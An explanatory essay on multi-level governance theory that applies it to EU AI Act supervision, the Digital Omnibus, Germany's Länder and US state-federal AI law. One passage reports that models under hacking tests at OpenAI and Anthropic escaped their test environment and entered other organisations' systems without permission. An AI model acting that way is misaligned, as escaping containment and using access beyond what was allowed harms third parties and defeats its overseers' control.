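# Multi-level governance theory and the layers of AI regulation

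## Hooghe and Marks's theory of authority spread across levels of government

Multi-level governance is the distribution of authority to make binding public decisions across several levels, from international bodies down to cities. The term comes from political science and is most closely associated with Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, who developed it to describe the European Union. The EU exercises authority over its member states without being a state itself, and older terms did not describe this well. The term is now used well beyond Europe. *Multi-level governance* (2024), a strategy note from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), applies it to any system in which international, national, regional and local levels share responsibility.

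In *A postfunctionalist theory of multilevel governance* (2020), Hooghe and Marks explain that they chose the word "governance" because "government" had come to mean the state, and they wanted a word that also covered binding decisions made above, below and alongside the state. Their basic unit is the jurisdiction, a body with authority over a defined territory, group or task, such as a country or a water board.

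### From regional subsidies to a claim about the state

The idea started with regional subsidies. In 1988 the leaders of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, agreed to double the structural funds, the money it spent on poorer regions, by 1993. A reform of the same year obliged national governments to plan and run the programmes together with regional authorities and the European Commission, the Community's executive. Marks studied the result and in 1993 described "a system of continuous negotiation among nested governments at several territorial tiers". That was the term's original meaning, as Hooghe and Marks (2003) recall in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*

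Marks was arguing against the state-centric view, which holds that national governments keep control of decisions above and below them, write the treaties, and represent all domestic interests in Brussels. *European Integration from the 1980s* (Marks, Hooghe and Blank 1996) argued that collective decision-making and supranational institutions dilute each state's sovereignty, and that national governments are also losing their position as go-between for domestic interests.

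Hooghe and Marks's *Multi-Level Governance and European Integration* (2001) makes the argument at book length. It argues that national governments remain "formidable participants" in EU policy-making, but that they share competences (the legal powers to act in a given field) with the levels above and below, and "control has slipped away from them". This is partly because member states decide together. Where they vote by qualified majority, a government can lose the vote and still have to apply the law. Regions have also stopped waiting for national governments to represent them. They have opened offices in Brussels and deal directly with Commission officials, who welcome allies inside the member states.

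In *Types of Multi-Level Governance* (2001), Hooghe and Marks examined 28 policy areas and judged that national states alone decided all of them in 1950 and none of them by 2000. No EU country had become more centralised since 1980, and half had passed authority to a regional tier. In *Multilevel governance* (2020), Hooghe, Marks and Schakel find new subnational tiers in 22 European countries since the 1960s. These figures show that authority has spread, but they don't show who prevails when the levels disagree, the question that matters most to state-centric scholars.

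The book devotes a chapter to why national leaders would let authority spread to other levels of government. Marks (1996) had already worked out an answer in *An actor-centred approach to multi-level governance*, which treats the state as a set of rules, not as a person. The politicians who hold office under those rules have elections to win and policies to push through, and defending the central state is rarely their only aim.

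Leaders sometimes want to give up authority to avoid blame. When De Gaulle wanted to cut French steel production, he quietly told the European authorities that 3,000 workers had to go and that it was up to them to do it. Leaders may also give up authority to bind their successors. A politician who cares more about low inflation than about the finance ministry's powers has good reason to hand monetary policy to an independent central bank, so that the next government cannot easily change it.

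In other cases, leaders would rather keep the authority but want something else more. Belgian governments, for example, gave authority to the regions because they wanted to keep the country from breaking up. Sometimes leaders want a power back and cannot get it. Returning a power from the EU to the member states generally requires every government to agree, so opponents need to win over only one. Firms and officials who have built their work around the existing arrangement will also resist.

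This account of politicians is more believable than one in which they guard sovereignty for its own sake. But nearly any transfer of authority will fit one of Marks's three situations after the event, and the scheme gives little help in predicting which transfers will occur.

### Scale against diversity

Economists have instead asked where authority should lie. In *Optimality and Authority*, Marks and Hooghe (2000) set out the economists' reasoning, drawing largely on Alberto Alesina and his co-authors, and then dispute it.

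The standard illustration is street lighting. If everybody wants the same lighting, only cost matters. One street can pay for a lamp but hardly for a generator, a city can afford both, and it may be cheapest to design the lamps once for the whole country. Cost therefore favours giving authority to higher levels of government. But people in one street may want a lamp every 35 feet for safety, while those a few streets away want no light shining into their bedrooms. Larger populations usually contain more disagreement of this kind, which favours giving authority to lower levels.

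Alesina and Enrico Spolaore put the trade-off into one line, which gives the utility U of a single person:

U = g(1 − a·l) + y − t

Here g is what the person gains from a public good when the government provides exactly the kind she wants. The distance between her preferences and the government's is l, and a measures how much of the benefit she loses as that distance grows. Her income before tax is y, and t is the tax she pays.

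In an invented example, g = 10 and everyone has the same income. A large jurisdiction spreads its costs over many taxpayers, so t = 1, but its policy is a compromise, so l = 0.5. A small jurisdiction's policy is closer to what its residents want, so l = 0.1, but it costs each of them more, so t = 3. Leaving income aside, the large jurisdiction yields 9 − 5a and the small one 7 − a. These are equal at a = 0.5, so people are better off in the large jurisdiction when a is lower and in the small one when it is higher. At a = 0.2, the large jurisdiction scores 8 and the small one 6.8; at a = 0.9, they score 4.5 and 6.1.

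The break-even point is the difference in tax divided by the product of g and the difference in distance, or 2/(10 × 0.4) = 0.5. If g doubles to 20, it falls to 0.25. People should therefore be more willing to pay extra for a government close to their own tastes when the good is more valuable, because in this formula a bad fit takes away a share of the benefit rather than a fixed amount.

Alesina and Spolaore assume that a government provides one public good. Marks and Hooghe drop this assumption, and the national state then looks like an odd compromise, too large for waste disposal and too small for climate policy. If every policy has its own best scale, n policies would need n levels of government. A milder conclusion is subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs at the lowest level able to perform it effectively. For economists, that is the lowest level that still captures economies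 of scale and any spillovers, which are costs or benefits that one jurisdiction's policy creates for people in another.

Nobody lives under a separate level of government for every task, partly because each additional government creates burdens. It needs its own staff and procedures, governments with overlapping powers can block one another, and citizens find the system harder to navigate. Giving a new task to an existing government is usually easier than founding another, so established levels tend to accumulate tasks whether or not they are the right size for them.

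Even with such costs added, Marks and Hooghe think the optimum poorly predicts where authority sits. People disagree about what a change of jurisdiction would bring, and they judge it through ideology, especially nationalism, so two people who want the same policies may want different institutions. Bad choices are not weeded out as they might be in a market, because reforms of this kind are rare and their effects are hard to judge. Rulers also want to keep their authority. Pakistan fought the secession of Bangladesh, and Russia that of Chechnya, at a cost that no future tax revenue could plausibly repay. Preferences also count unequally, since organised coalitions have more influence than scattered citizens. Constitutional change often needs supermajorities as well, so the median voter seldom decides the outcome.

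The formula is therefore best read as describing what is at stake when a task moves to a higher or lower level of government. Explaining why the task moved requires looking at politics.

### Type I and Type II

Scholars who agree that authority should be spread out still disagree about the form. Hooghe and Marks drew their well-known distinction between two forms in the 2001 paper, not in the book, and reduced it to four contrasts in the 2003 article.

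| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | General-purpose | Task-specific |
| Memberships | Do not overlap | Overlap |
| Number of levels | A few | No limit |
| Design | Durable, one plan for the whole system | Flexible, fitted to each problem |

Type I governance is the kind found in federations. Each citizen belongs to only one town, one region and one country, nested inside one another, and each of these handles many kinds of business through institutions meant to last. The powers of different levels can still overlap, and in federations they increasingly do, so two levels can regulate the same thing.

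Type II governance consists of bodies set up for a particular job, such as choosing a software standard or monitoring a river. Special districts in the United States are the best-documented case. Their number rose from 12,340 in 1952 to 35,356 in 2002, and 91 per cent of them had a single function, such as fire protection, libraries or cemeteries. A household may belong to several districts, and their borders cut across those of towns and counties.

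The two designs reflect different ideas of community. People often identify with a Type I jurisdiction and value its self-government for its own sake, whether or not it is efficient. Those who dislike its decisions argue and vote, because leaving means moving house or country. A Type II body concerns one part of a person's life, and many such bodies are easy to join and leave.

Type I and Type II are ideal types, and real systems mix them. American special districts are Type II bodies, but state laws create and limit them, so they operate within a Type I system. The EU bundles many policies for one territory, as Type I does, but it also has independent agencies and treaty opt-outs for particular countries, which Hooghe and Marks count as Type II features.

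### The coordination dilemma

When authority is divided, one jurisdiction's policy can spill over onto another. The two then have to coordinate or accept a bad result for somebody, and coordination takes time, information and bargaining. Hooghe and Marks call this the coordination dilemma. They take its central proposition from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf and name it Scharpf's law, which holds that as the number of affected parties grows, "negotiated solutions incur exponentially rising and eventually prohibitive transaction costs".

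Their explanation uses the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, although all do better if all cooperate. Two players who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating, because each can respond to cheating by cheating in turn. In a large group, cheats are harder to punish, and the temptation to leave the work to others grows.

That is a good reason to expect costs to rise, but it does not show that they rise exponentially. Whether they do depends on what the parties have to negotiate. If every jurisdiction must reach an understanding with every other, the number of pairs grows quadratically, as n(n − 1)/2, from 45 for ten jurisdictions to 1,225 for fifty. The number of possible coalitions does grow exponentially, roughly doubling with each new jurisdiction. Ten jurisdictions can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and fifty can form over a quadrillion.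 Requiring unanimity has a similar effect. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, ten parties all accept it about 35 per cent of the time and fifty about 0.5 per cent. If a central hub deals with each jurisdiction separately, however, n jurisdictions need only n links.

Scharpf's law therefore applies to open bargaining, where any coalition may form or any party may hold out. It overstates the difficulty of coordination among jurisdictions that negotiate in pairs, and overstates it even more for those that coordinate through a hub.

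The two types of governance limit these costs in different ways. Type I keeps the number of parties small. It has few levels of government, which differ widely in population (in the United States the median state has 3.76 million people and the median county 69,600), and jurisdictions at the same level do not overlap. Most Type I systems also have a court whose decisions are final. Officials who know that a higher authority can decide for them have a reason to settle first. Hooghe and Marks call this the "shadow of hierarchy," another phrase they borrow from Scharpf.

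Type II allows any number of bodies and is designed to leave them little to negotiate about. It is what the economist Herbert Simon called a nearly decomposable system, in which most interaction takes place within the parts rather than between them. Having thousands of fire districts and library districts is not a problem if they hardly affect each other.

Scholars dispute how often policy divides so neatly. In the late 1970s, seven overlapping jurisdictions ran public transport around San Francisco. Donald Chisholm studied them and concluded that informal contacts and agreements made the arrangement work well. Other scholars have found coordination between such bodies a persistent problem. By 2020 Hooghe and Marks were calling near-decomposability "a partial remedy", because the effects of policy spill across the boundaries of even the best-designed jurisdictions.

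### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complain that the theory describes more than it predicts. Marks and Hooghe conceded this about research on the EU in 2000, calling it "mainly descriptive". Trein (2023), in *Multi-level Governance*, reports that scholars accept the description of policy-making as extending over international, national, subnational and municipal arenas. But a state-centric scholar could accept this and still argue that national governments dominate every arena.

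In their 2020 reply, Hooghe and Marks set out a theory they call postfunctionalism. It keeps the functional premise that different public goods need to be provided at different scales and adds two more. The first is that the form of governance depends on how the participants see one another. A task-specific agreement can spell out most of what its members owe, but general-purpose government is an open-ended contract, which people enter only with others they trust to honour its spirit. The second is that political conflict shapes both people's sense of community and their sense of what is useful, so parties that define the nation as exclusive can block arrangements that would benefit everyone.

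The theory predicts that general-purpose authority should be rare, and task-specific bodies common, among peoples who share few norms. Evidence could contradict this prediction, which concerns the type of institution and not who wins inside it. Zürn (2020), in *Unravelling multi-level governance systems*, objects that Hooghe and Marks tend to treat scale and community as substitutes and so lose some of the potential of their own approach.

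Other critics accept that regions and supranational officials take part but see national governments as gatekeepers who decide how much influence they have. Some of their evidence comes from the structural funds, where the theory began. *The 1999 reform of the structural fund regulations* (2000) assessed later changes to the funds and concluded that central governments were "undoubtedly crucial" to them. State-centric scholars go further and argue that European integration strengthens national executives at home, because ministers sit in the Council, where the member states vote, and regional politicians and national parliaments mostly do not.

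Marks accepts much of this. Integration did at first move decisions to a place where government leaders were the only national actors with a seat. But he treats this as an early stage, after which the regions organised, opened offices in Brussels and won a formal advisory body, the Committee of the Regions, in the Maastricht Treaty. He also doesn't think leaders' control over treaties settles the matter, because they may use it to give authority away. His defence is weakest where it infers influence from access. An office in Brussels is a channel, and Marks himself notes that the strength of such ties varies decisively from country to country. On the funds, the gatekeeper view seems to fit the moments when governments rewrite the rules, while multi-level governance seems to fit the years of daily administration in between.

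The last main criticism is that when several levels of government share a decision, voters may not know whom to hold accountable. B. Guy Peters and Jon Pierre asked in the title of one essay whether multi-level governance was "a Faustian bargain". The problem follows from Marks's own explanation, in which leaders sometimes give up authority to escape blame. When British protesters objected to the export of live calves, the agriculture minister, William Waldegrave, told them to demonstrate in Brussels, where the important decisions were being made.

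Hooghe and Marks offer a partial answer. Type I jurisdictions usually have elected legislatures and courts, and because they handle many issues, they can weigh trade-offs among them in public. Type II bodies let people leave instead. That option helps little where leaving is impractical, or where only property owners may vote for the board, as in some American special districts. Hooghe and Marks ended their 2003 article with the open question of how each type limits or enables democracy.

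### Four questions for any case

To apply the theory to a policy field such as AI, one has to turn it into questions that one can answer by examining laws and institutions. Four questions are enough. Hooghe and Marks did not write this list, but each question rests on part of their argument.

Several levels of government may make the rules at once, and a government that votes on a rule does not necessarily control it.

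A level of government that writes a law may depend on another level for the inspectors and money to enforce it. Hooghe and Marks therefore want any measure of authority to include the power to tax and spend as well as the formal list of competences.

Parties negotiate in the "shadow of hierarchy" when a court or legislature can overrule them. Without such a body, agreement depends on bargaining and trust.

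Jurisdictions need to coordinate because their choices have spillovers, or effects on people in other jurisdictions. Those people often have no vote where the decision is made.

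## The EU AI Act: the Commission, the member states and Germany's Länder

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses. It also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the base for many products. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, but the Commission enforces only part of it. The supervisor may be in Brussels, a national capital or one of Germany's 16 federal states (Länder), depending on the product and who uses it.

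### A general-purpose model

A company that develops a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, the company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the threshold was quickly becoming outdated because smaller models were becoming more capable. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The company can contest the designation, ultimately before the EU's Court of Justice.

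Only the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office, and national authorities have no enforcement power of their own over them. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If those leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

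These powers took effect in August 2026, and their first prominent test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer both companies disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had left the test environment, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month.

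*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Whatever the outcome, the Commission is questioning two American companies without going through any national government.

### A hiring system

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the software and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure the system is accurate and secure. These requirements start to apply to hiring systems in December 2027.

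A national market surveillance authority normally checks whether AI systems on the market comply with EU law. It can demand a system's documentation, test the system, and order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If one does, the Commission decides whether the order was justified. If so, every member state must act against the system; otherwise, the first authority must withdraw its order. National officials thus inspect AI systems in the "shadow of hierarchy", since the Commission can overrule them and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission.

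### The Board, notified bodies and standards organisations

The European AI Board is meant to keep enforcement roughly consistent across the 27 member states. It has one representative per member state, with the EU's data protection supervisor as an observer, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Governance* page. It advises the Commission and the national authorities but cannot give them orders. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate, but may disagree with it.

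Notified bodies are organisations, often private testing companies, that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. National authorities approve these bodies, and the provider pays for the check. Outside regulated products such as medical devices, only biometric systems can require this outside check, and other providers assess their own systems. A hiring system, for example, can launch without anyone outside the company examining it, so oversight depends heavily on market surveillance afterwards.

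Private standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to comply. Monsees and Fuß, in *The AI Act in Germany*, credit this private system with fast development cycles, but late standards were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

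Most of these bodies fit fairly easily into Hooghe and Marks's two types, although Hooghe and Marks did not write about them. The EU, the member states and the Länder fit Type I because they are nested and general-purpose. Notified bodies and standards organisations fit Type II because each does one job, often across borders. The Board and the AI Office are mixed cases. Both have a single task, but the Board's members represent Type I governments, and the AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The Act relies on Type II bodies for technical expertise and leaves the power to order a product off the market with the EU and national governments.

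### What member states may still add

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones for the sake of the single market. Because of this harmonisation, a member state cannot impose extra requirements on the AI systems that the Act covers unless the Act allows it, much as federal preemption limits American states.

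The Act leaves some decisions to member states. They may pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition by the police. They may also offer workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI, so Germany could give employees more rights over workplace software. It is less clear whether this covers job applicants, who are not yet employees. Governments also choose their own enforcement authorities and set penalties within the Act's limits.

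Harmonisation prevents governments from adding rules more easily than it prevents authorities from interpreting the same rule differently. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) points out that an engineer assessing "robustness" will look for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art. For many properties, including bias, experts have not agreed on a threshold. Two national authorities could therefore apply the same article to the same hiring system and reach different conclusions.

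### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, before much of the Act had started to apply, the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the requirements for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

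The postponement will have effects long after 2027. A hiring system put on the market before the new date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. A company could launch one in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also moved power between levels. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus made this competence exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group. It also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The competence over systems built on a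 company's own model has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Hiring is not an exception, so which authority supervises hiring software depends on who made it.

| Hiring system | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the employer |
|---|---|---|
| A software company builds it on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
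| A model developer builds it on its own model and sells it | AI Office | National authority |
| A model developer builds it on its own model and uses it to recruit its own staff | AI Office | AI Office |
| A very large online platform builds it into its service for other employers | AI Office | National authority |

Two systems that look identical to an applicant may have different supervisors, depending on who trained the underlying model. In every row that involves a general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the model itself.

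For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that does not cooperate, and the money goes to the EU budget. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check that the coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. National authorities must assist, using the police if needed.

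A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. It may refuse if it gives reasons. It must also notify a national authority before removing a system from that country's market.

The rules on serious incidents are less reassuring. Providers supervised by the AI Office report incidents to it, and it must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The new provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred. If a system wrongly rejects applicants in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority.

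Some changes went the other way. The European Union moved the rules for AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into machinery law, and the Commission lost its power to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models through its own binding acts.

### Authority and capacity

The AI Office can do little with these powers without staff. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", and its preamble calls for a sufficient number of permanent specialists, but it sets no headcount and leaves funding to the EU's budget procedure. This is a serious gap in the law, because the Office has to compete with AI developers for people who can evaluate leading models.

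Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified a single point of contact, the office through which other authorities and the public can reach them. This count is an imperfect measure, because a government may have chosen its inspectors without notifying a contact, or may have notified a contact but have few inspectors. The EU cited the delay, along with the missing standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay also affects the new division of powers, because national requests to the AI Office must go through the single point of contact.

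### Germany, where the Länder have a share

Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. A first draft law lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended, and the next government presented its own in September 2025. The Bundestag passed the law, known as the KI-MIG, on 11 June 2026. The Bundesrat, where the governments of the Länder sit, approved it on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). An attempt to send it to the mediation committee, which settles disputes between the two chambers, failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The law took effect on 29 July.

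Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the default supervisor. Existing product regulators keep responsibility for their products. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises financial companies' AI where it is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The Länder supervise the AI that their own public bodies use, as well as journalistic and advertising uses in most media. For other sensitive uses, such as federal policing and border control, the law creates an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents.

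The Bundesnetzagentur supervises a private company in Munich that sorts CVs with AI, while an authority designated by Bavaria supervises a Bavarian ministry that uses the same software. The Bundesnetzagentur probably also supervises a bank that uses it, because recruiting staff is not directly connected with a regulated financial activity. Rejected applicants can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without knowing which authority is responsible. If it is another authority, the Bundesnetzagentur must forward the complaint and tell the applicant where it went.

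Earlier plans gave the federal level more power. Monsees and Fuß recount that several Länder and data protection authorities objected that a federal agency supervising Länder police and courts would infringe Länder autonomy. Yet the Länder did not want to keep every power. In comments printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Bundesrat asked the government to consider a single authority for the Act's prohibitions and wanted a wider role for BaFin. The final law adopted neither proposal. When it took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) noted that the Länder may still delegate supervision to it. The Länder seem to have been defending control over their own administrations more than control over AI.

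A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur gives the other authorities expert support on request and works towards uniform answers to legal questions. It may set up a committee of federal and Länder authorities, but it cannot tell a Land authority what to decide. Monsees and Fuß feared uneven enforcement and wanted the centre to have a clearer mandate to publish uniform interpretations. The law gives it the somewhat weaker power to issue general information and recommendations for inspections.

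Even within the federal government, the supervisor, the Bundesnetzagentur, cannot always enforce the Act alone. If it suspects that a federal tax authority has broken the Act, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. If the two cannot agree within the time limit, the case passes to the ministry, which is also responsible for the tax authority.

The Länder had been active on AI long before they had such powers. In an early explicit application of multi-level governance to AI, researchers searched the Länder governments' websites between March and September 2021. They collected 34 policy documents, at least one from each of the 16 Länder, and sorted their contents by theme. The documents dealt mainly with research and its transfer to business. Many Länder tied AI to local industry, such as cars in Baden-Württemberg, and some competed openly. Bavaria noted that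 its "strongest competitor", Baden-Württemberg, planned only 20 new professorships. Some Länder also cooperated, including with France. For regulation, the Länder mostly looked to the federal government.

The study shows that the Länder had their own AI policies and did not simply copy the federal government's. It could not show that they had authority, because strategy papers are not binding and counting their themes does not show whether a Land or the federal government prevails when they disagree. The KI-MIG is better evidence, because it allows a Land authority to enforce EU law against the Land's own ministries.

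### Hierarchy, network or learning

Novelli and colleagues read the Act as a system of multilevel administration, with EU bodies above national ones. They expect national agencies to move closer to the EU level as it gains staff and expertise, partly because the same officials work in national agencies and sit on EU committees. Their 2024 recommendations for Germany included a competence centre inside an existing regulator, which is close to what Germany built. This reading shows who can give orders to whom, but it explains less about how those at the top learn of problems.

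In *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, Decker starts from the AI Board and describes a polycentric system, in which formally independent decision centres make common policy together. Decker presents polycentricity as a complement to multi-level governance. The description fits the Board's daily work, but a state-centric scholar could also accept it, because the Board's members represent national governments and the Board cannot make binding decisions.

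Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that a purely hierarchical picture misses how information travels back up. In their model, companies produce evidence when they test their systems, authorities and other intermediate bodies gather it, and the Commission adapts the rules. Buscemi and colleagues turn this into a five-step cycle at local, national and European levels. A legal requirement becomes a test, and the results lead to reports, shared lessons and eventually better rules.

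So far, this mostly describes what ought to happen. Buscemi and colleagues themselves cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. It found limited evidence that the benefits to companies improved regulation more broadly. The Omnibus fits the model only in part. The EU changed the Act mainly in response to late standards and missing authorities, and hardly in response to the results of testing AI systems. The Commission also did not adapt the rules alone, since Parliament and the Council had to adopt the amendment. The hierarchical reading remains the most useful of these on the question of authority, provided that it allows for a coordinating body that cannot give orders, as in Germany.

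### Does the Omnibus favour the state-centric view?

A state-centric scholar can find considerable support in the Omnibus. Governments approved it in the Council. They kept supervision of most employers and other users, and the exceptions protect much of what states most want to control, including courts, policing and borders. Their delays in setting up authorities also helped to postpone the rules. The Committee of the Regions gave an opinion but had no vote.

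But the governments also needed Parliament's agreement, and the Council adopts laws of this kind by qualified majority. The Omnibus then removed some of the most powerful AI companies' products from the control of national authorities. A government that wanted to reverse this would need a new proposal from the Commission and majorities in both the Council and Parliament.

Governments gave authority away even while rewriting the rules, where the gatekeeper view is usually strongest. Marks's account of politicians allows for this, but a strict state-centric view has trouble explaining it. The adopted text does not show whether governments wanted to be rid of the task, traded it for the delay or could not stop the transfer. Votes and negotiating positions in the Council would be better evidence. The Omnibus supports multi-level governance theory in the case of companies that build products on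 their own models, but national governments and the Länder still hold most of the power to enforce the rules for police, courts and most employers.

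## The United States: federal power and state AI laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute like the EU AI Act, so the states may regulate AI under their general power to protect health, safety and consumers. The states also make most of the contract and tort law (the law of liability for injury) that applies when an AI system causes harm.

States lose this power where federal law preempts, or displaces, theirs. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are preempted. Courts can also infer preemption without such a clause when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left states no room to legislate, when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

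An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because the president does not make statutes. The president can use an order to direct federal officials to sue a state, and can attach conditions to federal money where Congress has left that choice to the executive branch. A federal agency can displace state law by regulation only if Congress gave it the power to do so.

### What the main state laws require

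California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains how the three laws differ.

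| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | Signed in July 2026 |

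These laws require disclosure but set few standards for its quality. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. In Illinois, the developer pays its own auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding.

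Colorado instead targeted the use of AI in consequential decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Its 2024 act required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, SB 189, relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

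### From the moratorium to the Colorado lawsuits

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators considered a five-year version, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

President Trump next tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority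 to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC seems to be right, since in a policy statement an agency only explains how it reads existing law. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with a federal one.

Colorado could have provided a court test, since xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 act, but the state rewrote the act before any court ruled. The rewrite weakened the law but left the administration without a precedent. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the executive order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order cannot be the whole explanation, at least in Colorado, because the governor had asked for changes when he signed the act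 in 2024 and the legislature had postponed it once before the order existed.

Colorado may have settled in the "shadow of hierarchy", but Illinois and Connecticut did not. Illinois passed its audit law seven months after the order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

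### What the Obernolte-Trahan draft would displace

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use.

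*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the laws that the sponsors meant to displace. Bullock thinks courts would displace more laws than those listed.

| State law | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Fall; federal versions take over |
| California AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Falls |
| California SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content | Falls in part |
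| Texas's TRAIGA, Colorado SB 189, some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Absent from the sponsors' list; almost certainly fall, in Bullock's view |
| Child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Uncertain |
| Other laws on deploying or using AI | Stay |
| General laws on civil rights, employment, copyright and privacy; product liability | Stay |

The sponsors describe the three frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill makes no such distinction.

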